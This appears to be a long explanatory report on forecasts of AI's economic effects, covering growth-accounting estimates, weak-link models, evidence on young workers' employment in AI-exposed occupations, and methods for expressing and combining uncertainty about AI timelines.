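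Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, put new numbers into the same framework and got 19.9%, 28 times as much. The new numbers came from an experiment in which over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did short professional tasks, either unaided or with one of 13 AI models. Those with AI earned 81.3% more per minute at a fixed rate per task. Each year of progress in the models also cut the time needed by about 8%. Merali assumed that this would continue, and used the productivity gain after five years as the average for the decade. By then, workers with AI would produce 1.813/0.92⁵, or 2.751, times as much as unaided workers, a gain of 175.1%. The result is 0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57, or 19.9%.

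The two calculations differ in three ways. Merali assumes that workers will gain much more from AI, and that firms will use it for every task it can help with, because running a model costs so little compared with a salary. The third difference looks like an error. Merali uses the 175% increase in output per hour where the formula requires a saving, which can't exceed 100%. Workers who produce 2.751 times as much per hour need 36% of the original time for each task, so they save 64%. The table shows the effect of each change.

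| Share of suitable tasks that firms automate | 27% saving (Acemoglu) | 64% saving (Merali's result, converted) | 175% (Merali's figure) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | 0.7% | 1.7% | 4.6% |
| 100% | 3.1% | 7.2% | 19.9% |

A fairer estimate from Merali's data is therefore about 7%. It would be about 12% if customers kept spending the same amount on these services as prices fell, and so bought more of them. Either figure is at least ten times Acemoglu's, and most of the remaining gap comes from the assumption about how many tasks firms will find worth automating.

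Acemoglu was cautious because early evidence about AI came from work that is easy to learn, such as customer service, where anyone can tell if the answer is right. Diagnosing a patient or teaching a class depends much more on context, and it can be hard to judge how well it was done. Allowing for this lowers Acemoglu's estimate to below 0.53%. The economist Anton Korinek instead treats difficulty as a continuous scale, with AI managing harder tasks as computing power grows. Acemoglu and Merali both used 20% as the share of tasks that AI can help with, which is probably far too low now because AI systems have become much more capable since Acemoglu wrote.

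But this formula cannot produce explosive growth, whatever the inputs, because it covers only today's tasks and their costs, and leaves out new products and faster scientific discovery. Even if AI did all human work for free, costs would fall by 57%, which is labour's share, and then stop falling.

### Weak links

Merali's experiment also measured the quality of work on analytical tasks. Graders gave unaided people an average of 3.5 out of 7, while the strongest models, working alone, scored up to about 6. People who used AI scored about 4.3 whichever model they had, so they improved weak models' drafts and made strong models' drafts worse. In this arrangement the person limited the quality of the result, though the participants had only a text chatbot and the tasks were short.

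Economists call a part of a process that limits the output of the whole a *weak link*. Suppose a job has ten necessary steps that take an hour each. If AI makes five of them instant, the job takes five hours instead of ten, and the same staff can complete only twice as many jobs. If AI makes nine instant, they can complete ten times as many. Most of the possible gain comes from automating the last few steps.

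The economist Charles Jones thinks the whole economy works like this. Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by an editor of the journal that published Jones's essay on the subject, reports his main examples. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so an unlimited free supply would make the country only about 2% richer. An ordinary computer today is roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is nowhere near 100 million times as productive. Average American incomes have grown at about 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, the car and the internet.

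One of Jones's illustrations is more pessimistic than the ten-step job. If AI replaced all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, output would rise by only 19% instead of doubling. In the ten-step job, staff who no longer have to do the automated steps can help with the rest, but an economy can't quickly turn accountants into nurses and builders. If nobody moves, a standard formula for the effect of making some tasks free and unlimited is

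output is multiplied by [1/(1 − *s*)]^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*)),

where *s* is the share of the economy that those tasks made up. The *elasticity of substitution*, *σ*, measures how easily more of one task can make up for a shortage of another. At zero it can't do so at all, and the formula applies to values below one.

| Share of tasks that become free | *σ* = 0.2 | *σ* = 0.5 | *σ* = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
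| 50% | 1.19 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 1.8 times | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 3.2 times | 100 times | 10,000 times |

A value of 0.2 reproduces Jones's 19%. Of two economists who agree that AI will do 90% of all work, one could expect output to rise by 80% while the other expects it to become a hundred times larger, depending on a number that nobody has measured for such an economy. Respondents to Karger's survey could therefore start from the same scenario and still disagree about its effects.

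Weak links make the economists' modest forecasts easier to defend. They forecast that rapid progress would make the economy of 2050 about 25% larger, which is not far from Jones's 19%. But Jones's example covers only cognitive work, and the rapid scenario also includes robots that can work in any home or factory. With such robots, the weak links would have to be things like land, energy, raw materials, official permission and customers who want a human to serve them. These could hold growth back for years, but they seem less likely to keep it at 3.5% two decades later, when people would have had strong incentives to build power stations and change the rules.

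In a preliminary paper, *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) include weak links in a model of American growth. They estimate that machines' productivity at any given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. On this account, automation helps mainly by moving tasks from people to machines, which improve faster, so much of the benefit arrives years after a task is automated.

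Their model can produce very different futures. Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), reports one result in which output is 4% higher by 2040 and an explosion in growth might become detectable some time after 2100. In the fastest scenario, which assumes progress like Moore's law in every task, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), argues that even this is too slow and expects at least 30%, partly because automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to assume. So weak links do not rule out rapid growth, and anyone who uses this model still needs a view about the speed of AI progress, as Cunningham would expect.

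In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) accepts that automation could speed up growth, but only once machines have taken over nearly all the weak links, so the biggest benefits would come late. Harm could arrive sooner, because breaking a single link is enough to damage a chain. An AI that was superhuman only at programming could help an attacker cripple the financial system long before it did much for national income. A forecaster who correctly predicted slow growth could therefore still miss the most serious disruption.

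### When AI does the research

Models of explosive growth add a feedback loop that the growth-accounting formula leaves out. Once someone discovers a better drug or chip design, everyone can use it at the same time, so new ideas are the main source of long-run growth. Until now, the slowly growing number of human researchers has limited the supply of ideas. If AI can do research, a richer economy can build more computers to do more research, which makes the economy richer again. As with the loop within AI research, growth accelerates only if the extra research outpaces the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

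The outcome depends heavily on how strong the loop is. Suppose an economy grows by 2% a year, so its output doubles in about 35 years. If each doubling of output also doubles the growth rate, the next doubling takes about 17 years and the one after that about 9, and output becomes infinite after roughly 70 years. If each doubling raises the growth rate by only a tenth, the same process takes about 380 years. No real economy can become infinite, so some other limit would take over first. Still, two economists can both believe in the loop while one expects explosive growth within a lifetime and the other expects nothing noticeable this century.

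Cunningham summarises two models in which AI has large economic effects. In Korinek and Suh's 2024 model, full automation within twenty years raises growth to about 18% a year. Everyone still has a job, but wages fall by about 85% once machines are no longer scarce, so the disruption would show up in pay rather than unemployment. In Epoch AI's 2025 model, GATE, world output grows by 30% a year by 2035 on the standard settings. Its lead author, Ege Erdil, later a founder of Mechanize, said he did not personally expect such growth so soon.

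In 2024, Erdil and his co-founder Tamay Besiroglu also reviewed the arguments for explosive growth. Although both regard full automation as inevitable, they put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at only about 50%, assuming somebody develops AI that can broadly replace human labour. The possible obstacles they listed included regulation, physical limits and the difficulty of making AI do what people want.

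People who forecast high growth in Karger's survey had the research loop in mind too. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the results, reports that the fifth of respondents with the highest growth forecasts for 2030 tended to expect breakthroughs in science and technology large enough to outweigh every obstacle to growth. Some added that national income might no longer be a meaningful measure in such a world.

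In May 2026, AI Frontiers found little sign of the loop in official data. American patents per researcher had not visibly risen, and new drugs took as long as ever to win approval. It suggested checking whether research output starts to grow with computing power instead of with the number of scientists. That is a good test, but it needs to cover many fields. AI has advanced quickly in mathematics, for example, which has fewer weak links than almost any other subject because a proof needs no laboratory, clinical trial or factory. Rapid progress there is therefore limited evidence about medicine or manufacturing.

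### Faster AI research and the wider world

AI research could speed up long before the rest of science does, because AI companies can run most of it on their own computers. In a small pilot survey by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, 8 specialists in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters estimated the chance that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. That would be a threefold acceleration. The median estimate was 20% among the specialists and 8% among the superforecasters.

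When both groups had to assume that AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, they nearly agreed, with medians of 20.5% for the specialists and 18% for the superforecasters. Much of their disagreement about acceleration was therefore about how capable AI would become, which a test could settle.

Specialists and superforecasters disagreed far more about the effects on society. The survey asked about four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The median specialist gave each event a chance above 18%, and the median superforecaster gave each a chance below 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates when asked to assume a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but the gap between them did not close. Specialists generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived and would transform the use of energy. Superforecasters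 doubted this because of physical barriers and the likelihood that people would intervene.

Eighteen people are too few to establish the size of these differences, and METR calls the results only suggestive. But they fit the pattern in the much larger survey of economists. METR's later estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before should make a threefold acceleration seem more likely to both groups. Judging by their answers, though, it would do little to change what either group expects to happen outside AI labs.

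## Forecasts of job loss and the employment record

Some of AI's effects outside the labs would show up in payroll and unemployment figures, and a few forecasts of job loss are now old enough to compare with them. Two famous forecasts from before ChatGPT are an estimate that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation and a warning that people should stop training radiologists. Both have a reputation as failures, partly because people remember them as predicting more than they did.

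### Frey and Osborne's 47%

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine learning researcher Michael Osborne published *The Future of Employment* as a working paper in 2013 and in a journal in 2017. They reached their figure in three steps:

1. With other machine learning researchers, they looked at the tasks in 70 occupations and judged whether computer-controlled equipment could do them all.
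2. They trained a statistical model to predict these judgements from nine features of each occupation, such as how much manual dexterity, originality or persuasion it needs.
3. The model gave each of 702 occupations a probability of being automatable. Occupations above 70% counted as high risk, and 47% of American workers had jobs in them.

Frey and Osborne's 47% is an estimate of what machines might become able to do. They suggested a period of "perhaps a decade or two", which ends in 2033, and did not try to estimate how many jobs firms would automate or how many new ones would appear. Unemployment of 4% in 2026 therefore can't show whether the estimate was right, and a rate of 30% couldn't have shown it either.

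Their ranking of occupations is easier to check, and parts of it look wrong. The model gave waiters a 94% chance of being automatable and developers of application software about 4%, because it counted originality as a barrier to automation. People still do most of the work of waiting tables, while programming has become one of the things AI does best. A student who used the ranking in 2013 to choose a safe career could have ended up in one of the occupations most exposed to AI. Karger and colleagues nevertheless say the framework is still the standard baseline for classifying occupations by their exposure to computerisation.

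### Hinton's advice on radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, then allowed that it might take ten (Chicago Booth Review, *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, 2026).

The ten years have now passed, and hospitals cannot find enough radiologists. The American College of Radiology calls the shortage a "crisis", and some imaging centres have backlogs of more than a month. Hinton was much closer to the truth about the technology. The college lists over 500 AI imaging products that American regulators have cleared, including tools that spot possible tumours, flag urgent scans and help to draft reports. Chicago Booth Review concludes that he was not wrong about the technology. This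 is a little generous, because a tool that spots tumours does not necessarily read every kind of scan better than a radiologist.

The larger mistake was to assume that automating one task would eliminate the job. Radiologists also compare scans with patients' histories, decide which cases are urgent, explain the results and sign the reports. An ageing population has needed more of all this. Suppose AI cuts the time a radiologist spends on each scan by 30%, while the number of scans grows by half. The work then takes 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05 times as many hours as before, so hospitals need 5% more radiologists.

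Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists could have done more harm than the forecast itself. Radiologists train for many years, so if students had followed the advice, hospitals would have fewer radiologists now. Even if AI replaces radiologists in the 2030s, the advice was at least a decade early.

### What Amodei predicted, and when to judge it

According to Axios's summary of a May 2025 interview, Amodei forecast that AI could "wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. In his own later version, which Tawil quotes, he gave the same share of jobs and period but no unemployment figure.

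The unemployment forecast can be judged in June 2030, when the government publishes the rate for May. The early end of the range passed in May 2026, and unemployment was 4.0% that November. This is only weak evidence against Amodei's forecast. If he had thought every date between one and five years equally likely, only an eighth of the probability would have fallen before November 2026. Unemployment can also rise quickly. It went from 5% to 10% in less than two years during the financial crisis of 2007–09, so a six-point rise by May 2030 would not require a record pace.

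Amodei has changed his explanation of how AI will affect jobs more than he has changed his dates. According to *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he said in May 2026 that if AI does 90% of a job, people can spend all their time on the other 10% and become about ten times as productive. A month later he said that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". The two statements are compatible only if customers do not want ten times as much of what these workers produce.

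### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence that AI is already reducing employment comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), first released in August 2025. They use records from the payroll company ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms. They sort occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or do, and compare how employment in each group has changed since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

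The first version reported that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to the less exposed ones, after allowing for changes that affected whole firms. The August 2026 revision puts the gap at 19%, but it uses a simpler measure, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in this age group fell by 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations is now 81% (0.89/1.10) of what it would have been if it had kept pace. By the same measure, the gap was already 15% in July 2025, so it has grown by four points in about a year.

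Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. Total employment at the firms rose by about 6%, and by 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Young workers have lost ground because firms hired fewer of them rather than dismissing more. The losses are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where people mainly use it to help with their work.

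AI would explain this pattern well, but other causes could explain parts of it too. The table shows how far employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind their employment in the least exposed fifth, after allowing for other differences between the occupations.

| Difference allowed for | Gap (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 3.6 |
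| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 4.1 |
| Working from home | 15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | 8.0 | 5.7 |

Controlling for interest rates and remote work makes little difference to the gap, but controlling for education halves it, and with all three controls the result is compatible with no effect. Something other than AI may have made firms hire fewer graduates. Alternatively, controlling for education may remove a real effect of AI, because language models are best at the written, standardised knowledge that degrees teach. Brynjolfsson and colleagues can't tell which explanation is right, and they present their results as descriptive facts, not estimates of what AI caused.

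The timing of the decline also makes it hard to attribute to AI. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research's *What is really happening to jobs?* cites two papers that find hiring in exposed occupations fell after the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022 but before ChatGPT was released. It adds that AI could do very little in 2022. In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, the decline becomes statistically clear only in 2024 with the broadest set of controls. This result makes an AI effect more believable but also smaller. However, the gap between exposed and other occupations has kept widening long after interest rates peaked.

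The dashboard's October 2026 update gives another reason for caution. Over the past year, employment of young women fell by 5.4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, but also by 3.6% in the least exposed fifth. A general shortage of openings for young women would explain most of the fall in the most exposed fifth. The gap was wider among young men, whose employment fell by 3.1% in the most exposed fifth and rose by 1.1% in the least exposed.

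### Whether adopting firms are the ones cutting jobs

If AI is replacing junior staff, firms that use it should hire fewer of them than firms that don't. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, tested this in Denmark. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 highly exposed occupations, from accountants to software developers, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared how adopters and non-adopters had changed since ChatGPT's release.

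Chatbots had made almost no difference to earnings or recorded hours, and the data rule out average effects larger than 2%. Denmark had the same decline in young people's employment in several exposed occupations, but workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not account for it. The share of early-career workers had fallen by about 0.6 percentage points, from roughly 8%. The data are consistent with an extra fall of at most 0.33 points at the 43% of workplaces that encouraged chatbots, so chatbots could explain at most 0.14 points (0.43 × 0.33), less than a quarter of the decline.

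This is strong evidence against the simplest account, in which a firm introduces a chatbot and stops recruiting graduates, but weaker evidence about AI in general. The records end in December 2024, before agents that can work through long tasks were widely available. A company that froze hiring because it expected AI to do the work later would also count as a non-adopter, and company heads were discussing such freezes in 2025.

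Studies of individual American firms have had mixed results. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger used job advertisements to identify firms that had adopted AI, and found fewer people entering junior roles there. SIEPR cites another study in which firms that bought AI systems increased employment by 10% over the next two years, though firms that are already growing may have more money to spend on AI.

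Humlum and Vestergaard did find changes in the work itself. Most chatbot users (85%) spent the time they saved on other tasks, and some took on new ones, such as checking AI's output. Users were also more likely to have changed occupation. The users who had changed occupation saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than other Danish workers did, but there were too few of them to affect the average. Chatbots may have helped them move, or people in a new occupation may find chatbots more useful.

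### Occupations, unemployment and wages

Martha Gimbel and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab studied changes in the *occupational mix*, the share of workers in each occupation. In the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, the mix changed slightly faster than in earlier periods. Datamation's *AI Hasn't Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025) quotes their conclusion that the difference is not large and "predates the widespread introduction of AI". Their summary for Brookings, *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, adds that the share of workers in jobs highly exposed to AI stayed steady and that the share of unemployed people who came from such jobs did not rise.

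This is consistent with the payroll findings. If a firm hires an experienced programmer instead of a graduate, its occupational mix stays the same. A measure that ignores age can rule out an upheaval but would miss most of what Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe.

In July 2026 Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, reviewed 18 months of the company's research and wrote that he did not see a "significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market". Unemployment had not risen faster among workers whose tasks people often use Claude to automate than among other workers. Using a different measure, SIEPR similarly found that unemployment has risen since 2022 by 0.77 points in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth.

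McCrory works for a company that would benefit if people worried less about job losses, though its chief executive is one of the most prominent people warning about them. A bigger problem with this evidence is that government statisticians classify unemployed people by their last job. Graduates who have never had a job aren't assigned an occupation, so these comparisons leave out many of the people a hiring freeze would hurt first. Unemployment among recent graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, 1.6 percentage points higher than three years earlier.

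The qualification "at least not because of AI" also makes it harder to score McCrory's forecast that unemployment would not be noticeably higher by July 2027. He will be right if unemployment stays low until then, but if it rises, economists will have to agree on the cause before they can judge the forecast.

A 2026 study by Davis, reported by Karger and colleagues, found that employment in highly exposed sectors had lagged behind the rest of the economy since late 2022 but that wages there had not fallen, as they might be expected to if firms needed fewer workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find that firms have adjusted employment rather than base pay. Steady wages are reassuring for people who already have jobs, but they are weak evidence of how easily others can find work. If a team has two senior staff on $100,000 and two juniors on $60,000, and the firm does not replace a junior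 who leaves, average pay rises from $80,000 to about $86,700 without anyone getting a raise.

### Why the early data cannot settle the matter

The latest national job figures are hard to attribute to one cause. American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000, yet unemployment fell from 4.1% to 4.0%. Rainey (2026) explains in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that thousands of people had left the labour force and so no longer counted as unemployed. One economist called the report "awesomely strong", while others were alarmed. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) linked the weak hiring to interest rates and inflation. Investment in AI helped manufacturers add 13,000 jobs.

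The labour force shrank by about a million over the year. If all those people had stayed and failed to find work, unemployment would have been about 4.6%. Many of them probably retired or left for other reasons. But the economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed expected rapid AI progress to lower labour-force participation, so the unemployment rate could miss part of the disruption.

An occupation is also counted as exposed to AI if AI could do or speed up many of its tasks, which does not mean AI will replace its workers. Higher productivity can lead an employer to want more workers or fewer. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, try to get closer to measuring replacement by combining what language models could do with what people use them for, but the result is still not a count of jobs lost. Company announcements do not provide a reliable count either. SIEPR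 notes that some firms that blame AI for redundancies may be reversing pandemic over-hiring or saving cash to invest in AI.

Firms usually stop hiring before they start dismissing people. Suppose a department has 100 junior staff, and 30% of them leave or are promoted each year. If the manager hires 15 replacements a year instead of 30, the department has 85 juniors after one year and about 75 after two, without dismissing anyone. A fall in hiring could therefore be an early sign of much larger losses. But hiring also falls in any slowdown, and since 2022 American firms have both hired and lost fewer workers in every age group, whether or not AI can do the work.

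For reasons like these, Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* calls the evidence inconclusive and claims of harm to particular groups premature. That is a fair assessment of the evidence on what AI has caused, but AI may still have had an effect, because current methods could easily miss a moderate one.

### How large an effect would show in national unemployment

Workers aged 22 to 25 held 7.4% of the jobs in the ADP sample in November 2022, and 57% of those jobs were in the two most exposed groups of occupations. Young workers in these occupations therefore held about 4.2% of all jobs in the sample. A 19% shortfall among them is 0.8% of all jobs. The table shows roughly how many percentage points this and larger losses would add to the unemployment rate, depending on how many of the people affected look for work and don't find it.

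| Share of these jobs lost | A quarter unemployed | Half unemployed | All unemployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19% | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| 100% | 1.1 | 2.1 | 4.2 |

Many of the people missing from exposed occupations have taken other jobs or stayed in education, so the quarter column may be the most realistic. In that column, the current shortfall raises the unemployment rate by 0.2 percentage points, about the margin of error for a monthly change in the official rate. AI could therefore have caused the entire gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured without a detectable change in national unemployment. The true effect is probably smaller, because the ADP sample has a larger share of exposed jobs than the economy as a whole and shows a larger gap than national surveys do.

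An increase of one percentage point in the unemployment rate might be noticeable outside a recession. If a quarter of the people affected became unemployed, AI would have to eliminate about 4% of all jobs to cause that increase. That is nearly as many jobs as this whole group of young workers holds.

By the same arithmetic, the two parts of Amodei's forecast do not fit together easily. Losing half of these jobs would raise unemployment from 4% to only about 6%, even if nobody affected found other work. Entry-level white-collar jobs would have to make up 12% of the labour force for the loss of half of them to raise unemployment to 10% by itself, and 32% to raise it to 20%. Some older people also have entry-level jobs, which closes part of the gap. But unemployment of 10–20% would almost certainly also require heavy losses among experienced workers, who have so far kept their jobs. If AI begins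 to cause disruption on that scale, employment of people in their thirties and forties in exposed occupations should start to fall well before 2030.

### The economists' letter of July 2026

In the same month as McCrory's statement, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a four-sentence open letter saying that institutions "must act now". Brynjolfsson's laboratory at Stanford organised the letter, and ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) quotes much of it. The letter warns that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. It lists large-scale job displacement among the risks.

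The ten years refer to AI's capabilities. The letter gives no date or probability for job losses, so someone who expects mass unemployment in 2029 could sign it, and so could someone who gives it a small chance in the 2040s. Economists disagree about the risk of mass unemployment. Weldon reports in *Even Economists Aren’t Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* that a panel of economists expected AI to change the job market but could not say whether it would cause unemployment.

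People can reasonably agree to act without agreeing on a date, if the action would be worth its cost on most of the dates they consider plausible. The letter does not show that any particular policy meets this condition, because it calls only for "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer AI towards helping people. Tawil is more specific and recommends that governments collect better data and run pilots of wage insurance and job training. These cost little compared with a national programme. A pilot would take several years to produce results, so if a government waited for unemployment to rise before starting one, the results would come too late to help the first people affected.

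## How to state uncertainty about dates

A government can start a wage insurance pilot without knowing when, or whether, mass job losses will come. But to choose the pilot's size and speed, officials need the probability of such losses within five years, within ten years and so on, which a single forecast year doesn't provide. Readers may also misunderstand what the year quoted in newspapers represents.

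### Why one year is a poor summary

Forecasts of AI dates are usually *skewed*. The event cannot happen before today, but it could be many decades away, so the distribution has a long tail on the late side. A simple distribution with this property is the *lognormal*, in which a wait of more than twice the median is exactly as likely as a wait of less than half the median. It needs two numbers, the median *m* and a spread *σ*:

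- *mode* (the most likely date) = *m* × e^(−*σ*²)
- *mean* (the average wait, weighted by probability) = *m* × e^(*σ*²/2)
- *80% interval* = *m* × e^(−1.28*σ*) to *m* × e^(1.28*σ*)

The table shows what these give for a median of 10 years and a *σ* of 1, counting from December 2026.

| Summary | Years from now | Date | Chance that the event has happened by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 2.8 | autumn 2029 | 10% |
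| Mode | 3.7 | summer 2030 | 16% |
| Median | 10 | end of 2036 | 50% |
| Mean | 16.5 | mid-2043 | 69% |
| 90th percentile | 36 | end of 2062 | 90% |

A single forecast can have a mode of 2030, a median of 2036 and a mean of 2043, and the forecaster could honestly give any of these as "the" date. The mode is the most misleading, because the forecaster thinks there is an 84% chance that the event will come later. The small chance of a very long wait makes the mean much later than the median, and if the forecaster gives any chance to "never", the mean is infinite. The median is the best of the three, but someone who hears "ten years" will probably imagine about eight to twelve, and this forecaster gives that range only a 16% chance.

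Journalists mistakenly compared a mode with a median when they covered *AI 2027*. The scenario was named after a year that Kokotajlo considered the most likely one. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) criticizes the Guardian, the Independent and other papers for comparing that year with the output of a new model run on median inputs, and reporting a long delay. The inputs were also Lifland's rather than Kokotajlo's, because the group's website showed Lifland's by default. Kokotajlo's median for AGI did move later, from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026, but comparing 2027 with a later median overstates the delay.

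### Ord's case for broad timelines

Toby Ord argues in a March 2026 essay for Forethought that everyone should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. Well-informed people have disagreed for years about when AI will transform the world. A forecaster who gives a narrow range must think it very unlikely that those who disagree see the matter more clearly, but among equals that happens about half the time. The people who disagree also come from different fields, and no single person is well placed to judge all their evidence.

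Ord adds that many of these people are less certain than their reputations suggest. Kokotajlo, for example, is known for expecting AI very soon. Ord reproduces his distribution for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its mode was 2028 and its median 2030, but its 80% interval ran from 2027 to beyond 2050, and Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of reaching that level by 2028. Ord also divides the distribution by American presidential terms: 28% for the current one, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later. Someone who prepared only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong one.

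Forecasters with very different medians can still give substantial probability to many of the same dates. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil each estimated when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Ord notes that their three curves had the same shape, stretched by different amounts, and overlapped considerably. Epoch AI's collection of leading estimates from that year also supports this, since every estimate had an 80% interval at least 50 years wide.

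Ord's distribution for transformative AI is more lopsided than the lognormal in the table. In the lognormal, the median is 3.6 times the 10th percentile, and the 90th percentile is 3.6 times the median. Ord's 80% interval runs from about 3 to 100 years from now, with a median of about 12 years (2038). His median is about four times the lower end, and the upper end is about eight times the median.

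Under such a distribution, two people can appear to disagree when both are right. One warns that AI could transform the world within three years, and the other replies that 10 to 20 years is more likely. With a median of 10 years and a *σ* of 1, the chances are 11% and 26%. Ord thinks a good deal of the public dispute is like this. He also fears that when a well-known year passes without such a change, people will dismiss everyone who mentioned it, and he expects some of this in 2027.

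Forecasters' revisions of their own estimates support Ord's conclusion better than the comparison between forecasters does. According to the AI Futures Project's reconstruction, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was roughly 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020 and 2030 by November 2020. Lifland's went from about 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025, then back to 2035 by the end of that year. Each had recently held a view that he now thought was decades off, so neither had to defer to a rival to see that a careful person could be that wrong.

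People do not seem to widen their ranges automatically when others disagree with them. *Tolerable Inflation, Intolerable Uncertainty* (2026) studied a survey in which each forecaster gave a full probability distribution for inflation. When inflation was below its target, their central estimates moved further apart, but each forecaster stayed as confident as before. If people who forecast AI behave the same way, a reader has to combine several forecasts to learn how uncertain the date is.

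### Combining several forecasters

The usual way to do this is a *weighted mixture*, also called a *linear pool*. For any date *t*, it averages the probabilities that the forecasters give:

chance by *t* = *w*₁ × *P*₁(*t*) + *w*₂ × *P*₂(*t*) + *w*₃ × *P*₃(*t*),

where the weights *w* add up to 1. Suppose three forecasters have lognormal distributions with medians of 4, 12 and 20 years, all with a *σ* of 1, and each gets a weight of one third.

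| Forecast | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 59% | 82% | 95% | 4 years | 1 to 14 years |
| Ben | 19% | 43% | 70% | 12 years | 3 to 43 years |
| Chloe | 8% | 24% | 50% | 20 years | 6 to 72 years |
| Mixture | 29% | 50% | 71% | 10 years | 2 to 46 years |

Many people would instead average the medians, which gives 12 years. Putting the same spread around that average gives exactly Ben's forecast, so the result is the same as ignoring Ana and Chloe. The chance of the event within 20 years hardly changes, but the chance within five years falls from 29% to 19%, so the shortcut does most harm to people who have to prepare for an early arrival.

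Averaging forecasters' medians is part of a respectable method that averages their dates at every percentile. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, proved that this method gives the same mean as a mixture, which averages the forecasters' probabilities, but always a lower variance. They also found that it performed better in forecasts of American growth and inflation. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence*, used 49 studies of expert judgement and concluded that mixtures perform better. A standard test rejected the averaged percentiles as statistically inaccurate in 28 of the studies, and equally weighted mixtures in only two.

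These findings are compatible, because the better method depends on whether the individual forecasts are too narrow. If they are, a mixture helps by widening the range. If each person has already allowed for the others' views, as Ord recommends, a mixture counts the disagreement twice and is too wide. *Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining* adds that one method can be better for the tails of a distribution and the other for its centre. For AI dates, a mixture seems the safer choice, since forecasters have often been surprised and the chance of an early date matters a lot to planners.

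A mixture also shows how much uncertainty a reader would miss by relying on one forecaster. Its variance is the average of the forecasters' own variances plus the variance of their means. In the inflation survey, individual uncertainty made up nine-tenths of the total when inflation was at its target, so a single forecaster conveyed nearly all of it. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that individual uncertainty and disagreement each made up about half of the variation in experts' forecasts about AI. Doubling the variance makes the standard deviation about 1.4 times as large, so as a rough guide, a typical expert's range needs to be 40% wider to represent the whole panel.

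Combining forecasts also requires a choice of weights. In *Combining forecasts*, a note published by the British government, Funk describes mixing forecasters' distributions with equal weights, but would prefer to give more weight to those with better records. Nobody has such a record for AGI, so equal weights are a sensible default, though other weights are still worth trying. Giving Ana half the weight and the others a quarter each raises the chance of AGI within five years from 29% to 36%, which would not change many plans.

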